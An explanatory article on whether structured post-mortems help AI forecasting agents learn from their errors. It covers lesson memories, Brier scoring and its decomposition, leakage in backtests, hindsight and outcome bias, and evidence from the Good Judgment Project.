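# Do forecasting-style post-mortems help AI agents learn from their own errors?

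## What is a forecasting-style post-mortem for an AI agent?

In forecasting, a post-mortem is a structured written review of a prediction, which the forecaster makes after the outcome is known in order to predict better next time. Human forecasters are often advised to write their predictions down as numbers, score them and review the misses. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) traces the research behind this advice to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in the 1980s began collecting checkable economic and political predictions from experts and waiting to see which came true. The experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group of people who did much better, the "superforecasters", whom he came to know through the Good Judgment Project, the team that won a tournament held by a US intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015.

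AI agents can follow the same routine. An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as web search or code, rather than answering once. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting agent as a loop in which the model picks an action, receives the result, updates its working state and repeats until it issues a forecast. The action may be a search, a calculation, a call to a statistical model or a note written to memory. An agent limited to a single pass, with answering as its only action, is just an ordinary prompted model. A routine designed for people may not work for agents, because a post-mortem depends on what the forecaster carries from one forecast to the next, and agents and people differ in this respect.

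### The routine, step by step

In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament for AI systems, and one of its questions was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Suppose an agent puts the probability at 30%. A post-mortem is possible only if the agent leaves a dated record of that number, its evidence and its reasons before anyone knows the answer. Metaculus had its in-house bots write four things before giving each yes/no probability: the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, a scenario that ends in No and a scenario that ends in Yes. With such a record, a later reviewer can check, for instance, whether the agent had considered the scenario that came about.

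The next step is to wait until the question resolves, when the forecast gets a score. The question's author needs to fix a date and a resolution rule beforehand, or the review turns into an argument about what the question meant. On the Brier scale, defined below, where lower is better, a 30% forecast scores 0.09 if the company does not file and 0.49 if it does.

Designs differ most in the diagnosis. *ForecastCompass* (2026), a memory system for forecasting agents, has the agent revisit the question with evidence that appeared after resolution. The agent writes a "retrospective trajectory", an account of which evidence and reasoning steps would have supported the actual outcome. The system compares this account with the original one and learns from the differences, but never uses it as a forecast. Because the agent already knows the outcome, it may write the second account to fit. Xu and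 colleagues also point out that a coherent written chain of reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its answer, and that agents sometimes reach conclusions their preceding steps do not support. A reviewer working from the record may therefore correct a flaw in the written reasoning that did not affect the forecast.

The agent next turns the diagnosis into a lesson. For the listing question, the lesson might be "when the press reports that a company is preparing to file, check how often such reports led to a filing within the time allowed." A store of such lessons, which the software shows to the agent on later tasks, is a lesson memory. *ForecastCompass* keeps a separate memory for each type of question and revises it over several rounds of diagnosing, pooling and rewriting, so that one odd result does not become a rule. The last step is retrieval. When a new question about a filing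 arrives, the software finds the lessons stored for that type of question and adds them to the prompt.

A post-mortem is a reflection written with knowledge of the outcome. Researchers use "reflection" more broadly, for any text in which a model diagnoses its own attempt. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, agents write such notes after failing a task.

A person can also do the review. Metaculus (2026), a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, reports that 66% of the winners in its autumn 2025 bot tournament went through their bots' logs and worst misses by hand, and that several caught confusions over units and dates that way. The maker of nostreambot, a leading open-source bot, reviews its biggest misses every month with the help of a command-line agent. A developer who finds such a fault can fix the bot's code, and the fix then applies to every later question, whereas a written lesson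 can help only if it is retrieved.

### Why a lesson has to go back into the prompt

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets, and these normally stay fixed once a company deploys the model. Within a session, everything in the model's context (the text it can read) also affects what it writes, but the model retains none of this when the session ends. Even if an agent writes a thorough analysis of its own overconfidence, it will be just as overconfident on the next question unless software puts that analysis back into its context.

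The analogy with human forecasters is weakest here. A person who reviews a bad miss learns from it and may never need to look at the notes again, but the agent retains only what is in its notes. Even a true lesson can therefore fail because the search does not find it, because it turns up on a question where it does not apply, or because the model reads it and carries on as before. However, a developer can read the whole memory, delete a bad entry to remove its effect entirely, or move the memory to a newer model, though the lessons will then describe the old model's errors.

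Training instead adjusts the model's weights. The developer uses resolved questions (questions whose outcomes are known) to make forecasts that scored well more likely. The change affects every later answer, and the agent doesn't have to retrieve anything. Training takes computing power and access to the weights, and nobody can tell what the model has learned by reading the new weights. When someone says that an agent "learned from its mistakes", they could mean either training or retrieval.

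### How to score a forecaster

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is easy to achieve and of little use on its own. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days, and says 30% every morning, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Useful forecasts also need refinement, the extent to which they separate events that happen from events that don't. The literature has several names for this quality. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* uses "discrimination" for a forecaster's tendency to give higher probabilities to outcomes that occur than to those that don't.

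The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes in both. For N yes/no questions, with f the stated probability and o the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), it is the mean squared error:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster scores 0 for being certain and right, 1 for being certain and wrong, and 0.25 for saying 50%, whatever the outcome. The score is strictly proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Many natural-looking alternatives lack this property. If forecasts were scored by their average distance from the outcome, for example, someone who thinks an event is 60% likely would do best to say 100%.

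To pull the two qualities apart, sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability. Let group k contain nₖ forecasts at probability fₖ, and let rₖ be the share of those events that happened. Then the score splits exactly into two sums:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − rₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) × rₖ(1 − rₖ)

The left-hand sum is the calibration term, the squared gap between what the forecaster said and what happened. The right-hand sum is the refinement term, which shrinks as each group gets closer to having all of its events happen or none of them.

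Expected calibration error (ECE), the measure most common in work on language models, keeps only the gap and does not square it:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |fₖ − rₖ|

In practice the groups are bins, such as 70% to 80%, and fₖ is the average forecast in the bin, so the result depends somewhat on where the researcher sets the bin edges. When a model answers a question or attempts a task, fₖ is its stated confidence of being right and rₖ is how often it was right.

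Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and six of them happen. The squared error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for each of the six and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for each of the other four, so the average score is 0.28. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Saying 60% every time would have scored 0.24, and that improvement of 0.04 is the square of the calibration gap, 0.2. To score below 0.24, the forecaster has to distinguish likelier events from less likely ones. If better research had split the ten into five likelier events, of which four happened, and five less likely ones, of which two happened, forecasts of 80% for the first group and 40% for the second would have scored 0.20.

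| Forecasts on the ten events | Brier score | Calibration term | Refinement term | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 50% on all | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 60% on all | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

ECE doesn't distinguish the last two rows, although the forecaster in the last row clearly knows more. If a paper reports only ECE, readers can't tell whether its agent learned anything about the world or just learned to hedge.

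Papers also differ in which version of the Brier score they use, so comparing their scores requires checking the version. Brier's original 1950 version adds up the squared errors over every possible outcome, which on a yes/no question counts the same error twice, once for Yes and once for No. The scale then runs from 0 to 2, the ten forecasts at 80% score 0.56, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.50. A score of 0.20 may therefore be good or very good, depending on the version.

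*Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) recently proposed a third scale, the Brier Index. It is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so perfect foresight scores 100 and constant forecasts of 50% score 50. The ten forecasts at 80% score about 47. The three researchers first called the index strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute, where they work, acknowledged the error after a reader objected. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute distance between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster who thinks an event is more likely than not gets the best expected score by saying 100%. The correction doesn't affect rankings over many questions, which the index makes easier to read, but a post-mortem that reported the index for each question would teach an agent to be overconfident.

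### What a post-mortem could improve

"Learning from errors" covers several changes that call for different evidence. The smallest is a change only in the stated probability. The agent searches and reasons as it did before, but says 60% where it would have said 80%. In the table, this is the move from the first row to the third. It is a real gain, but a statistical formula fitted to past forecasts (recalibration) can make the same adjustment without a diagnosis or a written explanation. A post-mortem that does only this is therefore worthwhile only if it beats the formula.

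A more ambitious post-mortem changes how the agent reasons and searches for information. Metaculus' synthesis mentions bots that mistook open questions for resolved ones and so submitted near-certain forecasts. A lesson that made the agent check whether a question is still open would prevent this kind of error. A lesson to work out base rates, meaning how often events of that kind happen in general, might also help. Among the winners of the autumn 2025 tournament, bots whose makers reported doing this rigorously tended to score higher (r = 0.38), although a correlation in a survey cannot show that the base rates caused the higher scores. These improvements should appear in the refinement term, which recalibration by formula barely changes.

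Another measure is task success. An agent that repairs software or fills in forms may state no probability at all, and its developer wants to know how often it completes the job. Success and calibration can move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks and reports 60% confidence each time. If its lessons raise the success rate to 80% but its stated confidence stays at 60%, the agent has become much more useful, yet its ECE has risen from 0 to 0.20. Another agent might learn to predict its own failures accurately and still fail as often as before. Much of the research on reflection measures task success, and those results are not evidence about calibration.

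### Live benchmarks and backtests

Testing any of this on forecasts requires questions with answers, and there are two ways to get them. One is a live benchmark, which asks about future events and waits for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known one, ForecastBench, and regularly renews its 1,000 questions. Epoch AI describes two kinds of question. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, while software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic and conflict databases. New entrants face new questions, so raw scores would partly reflect how hard each entrant's questions happened to be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the benchmark therefore adjusts each score for question difficulty, which lets it rank forecasters who have answered none of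 the same questions.

Work on agents also often mentions Prophet Arena, which takes its questions from live prediction markets, and FutureX, which gives agents new questions every day and lets them search the web for evidence. Metaculus runs its own series, which *FutureEval* (2026) describes as a model leaderboard with one fixed prompt, seasonal tournaments in which developers enter bots for prize money, and a human baseline from hand-picked "Pro" forecasters. In spring 2026 the series had 173 bots on 297 scored questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, and their forecasts were hidden so that no bot could copy them. A smaller contest, MiniBench, runs every two weeks. The short cycle matters for anyone building a lesson memory, since an agent cannot write a post-mortem until a question resolves.

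The alternative is backtesting, in which the agent forecasts questions that have already resolved, with everything published after the forecast date hidden. A researcher can run a year of forecasts in an afternoon. The danger is leakage, which happens when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through the evidence, as when a search returns an article from after the cut-off, from leakage through the weights, when the training data already contained the answer. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not fix the second kind. Metaculus cites an experiment, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, that measured a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to act as though they did not know the outcome. Metaculus also discusses a paper by Phan and colleagues, whose system scored 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions against 0.0952 for the human crowd.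 The system's lead depended on a statistical adjustment that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts, leakage through search was plausible, and an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed.

Post-mortems create another way for information to leak, because lessons are written after an outcome is known. If an agent reviews a question that resolved in June and then forecasts another as of May, the lesson may reveal what happened in June. *ForecastCompass* guards against this by updating its memory at each stage only from questions that have already resolved by then. Any backtest of a lesson memory needs the same safeguard, and a reader should check for it before looking at the score.

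### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The best AI systems are now roughly level with the best people on conventional forecasting questions, which ask "will this happen by that date?" In the newest comparison, from 1 December, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten Metaculus Pros beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead nowhere near statistically significant (p = 0.935). The Pros had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten Pros still finished above every individual bot. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Harford gives Brier Index figures of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the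 best specialised AI, 62.8 for ordinary people and over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from the superforecasters' own firm, fairly objects that the human figure comes from a single round in 2024. The institute lists the same caveat, which does not apply to the Metaculus result because people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. Crowd forecasts, such as prediction market prices, are harder to beat. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench up to 11 August, including the superforecasters, none reliably improved on the market price they were shown. AI systems also did markedly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) about a year ago, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The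 experts Alexander consulted thought that AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on these questions.

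## How much can a single wrong forecast teach?

A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions are wrong about one time in five. So if an agent gives an 80% chance that a company will file for a stock-market listing by mid-March, and the company does not file, the agent may have done nothing wrong.

One miss at 80% is only weak evidence that an agent is overconfident. Suppose the agent is either calibrated, so that events it gives 80% happen 80% of the time, or overconfident, so that they happen only 60% of the time. The chance of a miss is 0.2 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, so one miss favours overconfidence by 2 to 1. A reviewer who started at even odds should now think overconfidence 67% likely, and one who trusted the agent and started at 20% should move to 33%. A success favours calibration by 0.8/0.6, or 4 to 3. Misses at extreme probabilities are more informative. If an agent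 says 99% and the two candidate rates are 99% and 90%, a single miss favours overconfidence by 10 to 1.

Proper evidence of overconfidence takes many forecasts. The usual standard is a test that wrongly flags a calibrated agent 5% of the time (the significance level) and catches an overconfident one 80% of the time (the power). If the agent says 80% and the true rate is 70%, the number of forecasts it must have made at that level is

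n = [(1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 137

or about 140. The same formula gives 36 forecasts if the true rate is 60%, and roughly 530 if it is 75%. A bot that put a tenth of the 297 questions in Metaculus' spring 2026 series near 80% would need almost five series of that size to detect a ten-point error at that level.

A perfectly calibrated agent that makes 100 forecasts at 80% and writes a lesson after every miss will write about 20 lessons, each explaining a fault that may not exist. If those lessons lower its forecasts on such questions to 70%, its average Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.17. Part of the problem is that the agent writes nothing after a success. A sound rule would raise an 80% forecast slightly after each success and lower it by four times as much after each miss. For a calibrated agent, these adjustments cancel out because successes are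 four times as common. An agent that reacts only to misses makes only the downward adjustments.

Such lessons can also look effective when they do nothing. Suppose an agent always forecasts 80% for events that happen 80% of the time. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.64 on each miss and averages 0.16 on the forecasts that follow, so its scores improve after almost every lesson. A developer can tell whether the lessons helped only by comparing the agent with a copy that never received them.

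The written record of a forecast can give much stronger evidence of a mistake than the outcome does. Some of the tournament winners Metaculus surveyed found confusion over units in their bots' logs, which is a mistake whether or not the forecast comes true. In cases like this, the missed forecast is only a reason to check the log. Often the check will find little. When experts reviewed 130 poorly scored forecasts, they found significant reasoning errors in only 24.

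### Why forecasts miss

Chance is one of several causes of a wrong forecast, and written lessons work much better for some causes than for others. The examples below all concern the company that did not file.

| Cause | Example | Could a written lesson fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Filing was likely, but share prices fell sharply in the final week | No |
| Missing evidence | The agent never found a report that the auditors wanted more time | Yes, if the report was public and the lesson leads the agent to that kind of source |
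| Poor judgement | The agent treated "preparing to file" as nearly the same as filing | Yes, if the agent applies the lesson |
| False recall | The agent "remembered" an announcement that the company never made | Partly: the agent can learn to check, but the false memory stays in its weights |
| Inconsistency between runs | The agent would have said 60% if asked again | No, though averaging several runs helps |

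A single miss can have several of these causes at once, and the outcome alone does not show which ones were involved. To detect false recall, the reviewer has to check the facts in the agent's record against a reliable source, and to detect inconsistency, the developer has to run the same question again.

False recall may deserve more attention than ignorance. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 1,300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had resolved in 2023 and 2024. They asked each model whether it remembered the outcome and graded the answers as wrong, right with factual errors in the details, or fully right. One model's answer, for instance, correctly said that Anna Sawai had won an Emmy but dated the ceremony a week late. For each question, they then checked whether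 the model's memory of the ten most similar past questions predicted its error.

Confident false memories were the strongest predictor of bad forecasts. A model that remembered all ten neighbouring outcomes wrongly would have a Brier score about 0.20 higher than one that remembered all ten with some errors of detail. A model that remembered none of the ten would score 0.07 higher than the same baseline. Fully accurate memories brought no detectable benefit over those with some errors of detail.

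The result is suggestive but has large caveats. The study is observational, and Bhaskara and colleagues acknowledge that thin training data on a topic could cause both the false memories and the bad forecasts. Their main regression also includes questions that resolved before the models' training data ended, so the forecasts, like the recall answers, partly reflect memory. For open questions, they could only compare forecasts with market prices. Better recall of similar events went with a smaller squared distance from the price, but three of their other tests on open questions found nothing. The models also had no search tools. An agent that can search could follow a lesson such as "look up last year's result instead of relying on memory", which may well be among the more useful lessons a post-mortem can produce.

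### Bias and noise

Errors of judgement come in two forms. Bias is the average error in one direction, as when an agent's forecasts run ten points too high. Noise is scatter among judgements that ought to be identical, as when the same agent gives different answers to the same question on different runs. If p is the true probability of an event, the expected Brier score splits into three parts:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + bias² + noise²

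Here bias is the gap between the agent's average forecast and p, and noise is the standard deviation of its forecasts across runs. The term p(1 − p) is the error due to chance, which no forecaster can remove.

Two hypothetical agents face questions where the true probability is 80%. The biased agent always says 90%. The noisy agent says 70% on half of its runs and 90% on the other half. Both have an expected score of 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17. Each then says 90% for an event that doesn't happen and receives the lesson "be less confident", which lowers all its later forecasts by ten points. The biased agent now says 80%, and its expected score improves to 0.16. The noisy agent now says 60% or 80%, so its forecasts are as scattered as before but ten points too low on average, and its expected score worsens to 0.18.

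The lesson could instead pull every forecast halfway towards 50%. The noisy agent would then forecast 60% or 70%, which is less scattered but 15 points too low on average, and its score would be 0.185. Averaging one run of each kind would give 80% and a score of 0.16. But the reviewer who wrote the lesson saw the same thing in both cases, a 90% forecast that missed.

### How knowing the outcome distorts a review

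Besides having too little data, a reviewer may also be biased by knowing the outcome. Psychologists have found that people who know how things turned out tend to see the outcome as more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff published the original experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. For four other groups, the account ended with a sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, a different one for each group, so three of the four groups were told something false. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher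 probability than those who had not, by 10.8 points on average. In one version of the Gurkha experiment, students gave British victory a probability of 34% without the added sentence and 57% when it said the British had won.

The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. They gave the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" an average of 5.8 if they had read that the British won, 4.1 if they had read that the Gurkhas won, and 4.3 if they knew no outcome. A post-mortem requires the same kind of judgement about which evidence the forecaster should have weighed more heavily.

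In a further experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They still gave the reported outcomes probabilities 9.2 points higher. In related work, people who had made predictions before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had occurred. An agent with a dated record of its forecasts can avoid that memory error, but it can still misjudge which evidence mattered.

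Fischhoff argued that hindsight bias obstructs learning. People who think an outcome was likely all along aren't surprised by it, so they see little reason to change the rules that produced the forecast. The bias can also lead a reviewer to blame a forecaster for missing signals that look clear only in hindsight.

Attempts to replicate this experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the replication atlas of the open-science project FORRT, lists three. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an exploratory analysis that combined all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The atlas lists another failure from 2024, but its topic and wording are so close to those of the Brazilian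 study that the two may report the same data.

Outcome bias is a different fault, in which the reviewer knows the odds and still grades the decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students a set of medical decisions to rate from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with heart surgery that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. Each student saw the case twice, well apart in the list, once with a patient who survived and once with a patient who died. The average rating was 0.85 after survival and −0.05 after death. Across seven such pairs, good outcomes raised the rating by 0.70. Seven of the eight students the researchers asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

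The students might have suspected that the physician knew something they did not, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles, where nobody could know more than the stated odds. A man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Someone reviewing an 80% forecast that missed is in a very similar position.

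Outcome bias has replicated well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a case. They found effects of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.64 even among participants who said outcomes should not matter.

Outcomes also influence professional reviewers. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored identical diagnostic decisions 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. They also wrote more criticism after bad outcomes. Most of their feedback was about the trainee's process, so a trainee reading it would have struggled to tell that the outcome had influenced it. Outcomes could influence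 an agent's lessons in the same hard-to-detect way.

### Do language models share these biases?

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. Those models are now old, and a newer test is more encouraging. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. The models first estimated how likely a consequence was. In separate sessions, Jhang told them that the consequence had happened and asked them to ignore this and estimate from the situation alone.

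People in Fischhoff's version of this task gave higher estimates, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two levels of reasoning effort) gave slightly lower ones. Jhang had planned to test only for an increase, so the decrease is a descriptive result. Its cause is unknown, though the models may be overcorrecting. When Jhang asked the same question without the instruction to set the outcome aside, estimates were higher than with it, by 3.9 points for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.9 for Gemini at the higher setting. The instruction therefore seems to matter, and a developer can easily add it to a post-mortem prompt. Jhang also cites 2026 work by Matsuura and colleagues, who found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models judged patients' medical timelines.

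Telling a model to ignore an outcome it learned in training only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 resolved forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Without the instruction, the models scored much better on questions whose answers were in their training data than on later ones. The instruction removed only about half of that advantage. Models trained for reasoning kept a larger advantage than the rest, although 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events. A post-mortem can therefore appear to set the outcome aside even when the outcome shaped it. This is a reason for caution about the retrospective accounts that *ForecastCompass* uses.

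Neither experiment had a model review its own miss. Nor did either measure which evidence a model considers important once it knows the outcome, where hindsight would most distort a lesson. A safer design withholds the outcome at first. In the context of discrimination and flattery, Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, distinguish telling a model to ignore information from denying it access. In a post-mortem, denying access would mean having a second model grade the dated record before it learns what happened.

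These experiments concern hindsight bias. A developer could check an agent for outcome bias by copying Baron and Hershey's design. The reviewing model would see the same record in two separate sessions, each with a different outcome, and the developer would compare the lessons. If the model praises the reasoning in one session and faults it in the other, its lessons reflect the luck of the outcome.

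### What many outcomes can teach

Defenders of post-mortems can fairly reply that an agent can learn from many outcomes together. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can properly change beliefs about probabilities, but "only within a sequence of similar decisions". In the likelihood calculation at the start of this section, one miss gave odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a true rate of 60% over one of 80%. If an agent makes 50 forecasts at 80% and 20 of them miss, those odds rise to about 190 to 1.

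The forecasts don't all have to be at 80%. Suppose an agent has answered 200 questions on whether a company will do something by a given date. Its probabilities add up to 90, so it expected about 90 of the events to happen, but only 60 did. If the agent were calibrated and the questions independent, the standard deviation of that count would be at most √(200 × 0.25), or about 7. A shortfall of 30 is more than four standard deviations and would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The agent has good reason to write down that companies act later than it tends to expect, even if it cannot explain any single miss.

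People seem able to learn in this way. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2023), Groß and colleagues found that people who learned the true values for some objects made better estimates for new objects of the same kind. Their memories of their own earlier estimates also shifted towards the truth, which a written record prevents.

Pooling forecasts can test a diagnosis as well as a probability, if the reviewer also reads the records of successful forecasts. If the agent skipped base rates in half of its misses and half of its successes, skipping them probably doesn't explain the misses. If it skipped them in half of its misses but only a fifth of its successes, a lesson about base rates has some support.

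The questions need to be reasonably independent, because ten forecasts that all depend on the same election provide little more evidence than one. Narrow question types take a long time to collect enough forecasts, while broad ones can hide errors that cancel out. An agent that sorts its record into twenty types and tests each at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

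## Do debiasing training and error review make people better forecasters?

People who take a short course in forecasting methods make somewhat more accurate forecasts for months afterwards. Reviewing their own errors may also help, but this is much less certain. Most research on error review concerns tasks such as resuscitating a patient or navigating a route, where a mistake is usually easier to identify than in a forecast.

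### The Good Judgment Project trials

The strongest evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers won the US intelligence forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports randomised trials of debiasing training (teaching people to recognise and counter systematic errors of judgement) in all four seasons of the tournament. The researchers tested volunteers' reasoning and motivation, then assigned them to a training group or a control group. Volunteers who came back the next year stayed in the same group. The training took less than an hour.

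Each season had 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and could revise their probabilities until a question closed. The researchers averaged each person's Brier score over the days a question was open. They standardised scores within each question so that nobody gained by picking easy ones. The scores below are on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

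| Season | Untrained forecasters | Brier score | Trained forecasters | Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12, probability course | 152 | 0.42 | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2011–12, scenario course | 152 | 0.42 | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2012–13 | 194 | 0.39 | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 116 | 0.34 | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 131 | 0.38 | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 6 to 11%, although its results include the 12% of the second season. On the more common scale from 0 to 1, the gains are only about 0.01 to 0.025. But a forecaster would have to remove a constant error of 10 to 16 percentage points to gain as much, by the formula for bias and noise in the previous section. That is a good result for an hour of training. The effect also lasted. Trained forecasters were ahead at both the beginning and the end of each season, which ran for eight to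 ten months.

The researchers counted only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a season, and the training may have influenced who attempted that many. The volunteers were also unusual. In the last two seasons, about 83% were men, and 67% reported some graduate education.

### What the training taught, and where post-mortems came in

In the first season, the probability course taught five principles under the acronym CHAMP: comparison classes, historical trends, averaging, mathematical models and predictable biases. The scenario course taught people to challenge assumptions and think through best and worst cases. The researchers merged the two courses in 2012. In 2013, after observing their best forecasters, they revised the principles, added some political science and changed the acronym to CHAMPS KNOW. The P now stood for "post-mortem analysis" instead of "predictable biases".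 The new lesson advised forecasters on how to review past mistakes and successes for ways to improve.

In the last season, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes for the principles they had used. The researchers compared forecast scores across the principles.

| Principle | What it asks of the forecaster | Explanations | Mean score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Work out how often similar events happen | 580 | 0.17 |
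| Hunt for information | Find relevant evidence | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Adjust | Update for news and the passage of time | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Models | Look for mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Post-mortems | Review past forecasts | 88 | 1.04 |
| Select | Put effort where it is likely to pay off | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | Study the main actors' goals and limits | 1,506 | 0.36 |
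| Norms | Consider the rules of institutions | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | Look for influence from below, such as popular movements | 531 | 0.63 |
| Wildcards | Allow for shocks | 400 | 0.40 |

When the researchers tested all ten principles together, only the use of comparison classes correlated with significantly better scores. For the company in the earlier examples, the comparison class would be other companies that the press had reported were preparing a listing. The correlation may not be causal, since people who look up base rates may also be more careful in other ways.

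Post-mortems had the worst scores, and the difference was significant. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is because people normally conduct post-mortems after inaccurate forecasts, which is plausible. If so, the result doesn't show that post-mortems make forecasts worse. The post-mortem box was also ticked for only 88 of 6,714 explanations.

The trials therefore cannot show whether post-mortems work, because no group took the post-mortem lesson alone or the rest of the course without it. The courses in the first two seasons had no post-mortem principle and produced gains of 10 to 12%, so forecasting training can work without post-mortems. The courses in the last two seasons had one and produced gains of 6 and 7%. This drop is not evidence that post-mortems do harm, because the questions, the people and the rest of the course also changed.

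Tetlock, who helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, nevertheless recommends post-mortems. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, lists his advice to look for the errors behind one's mistakes while guarding against hindsight bias. Tetlock has also written that "perpetual beta", a commitment to updating one's beliefs and to self-improvement, predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence. This is the best-known claim in favour of constant self-review, but Kokotajlo could not find data behind it or a measurable definition of perpetual beta.

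### Practice and ability

Chang and colleagues also credit practice, which they measured as the number of forecasts a person made per question. People who made more scored better in every season. But someone who revises a forecast in week six has more news than in week one, and still does not know whether the first forecast was right. The measure therefore reflects how diligently people update more than how much they learn from their errors.

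Comparing veterans with newcomers is a better test of learning from experience. All forecasters had a written record of their probabilities, could see their scores and ranking, and could explain their reasoning in a text box. If a season of forecasting with these tools made people more accurate, returning members of the control group should have done better than new ones. In 2012–13, both groups scored 0.39. In 2013–14, the veterans did slightly worse, scoring 0.36 to the newcomers' 0.33 (lower is better). Across the trained and untrained groups, prior experience did not significantly improve accuracy.

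A season of recording and scoring forecasts did not, by itself, make ordinary volunteers noticeably better in the next. The comparison is imperfect because people chose whether to return and the project moved the best 2% of each group into its superforecaster teams, though removing so few people could not hide a large gain among the rest.

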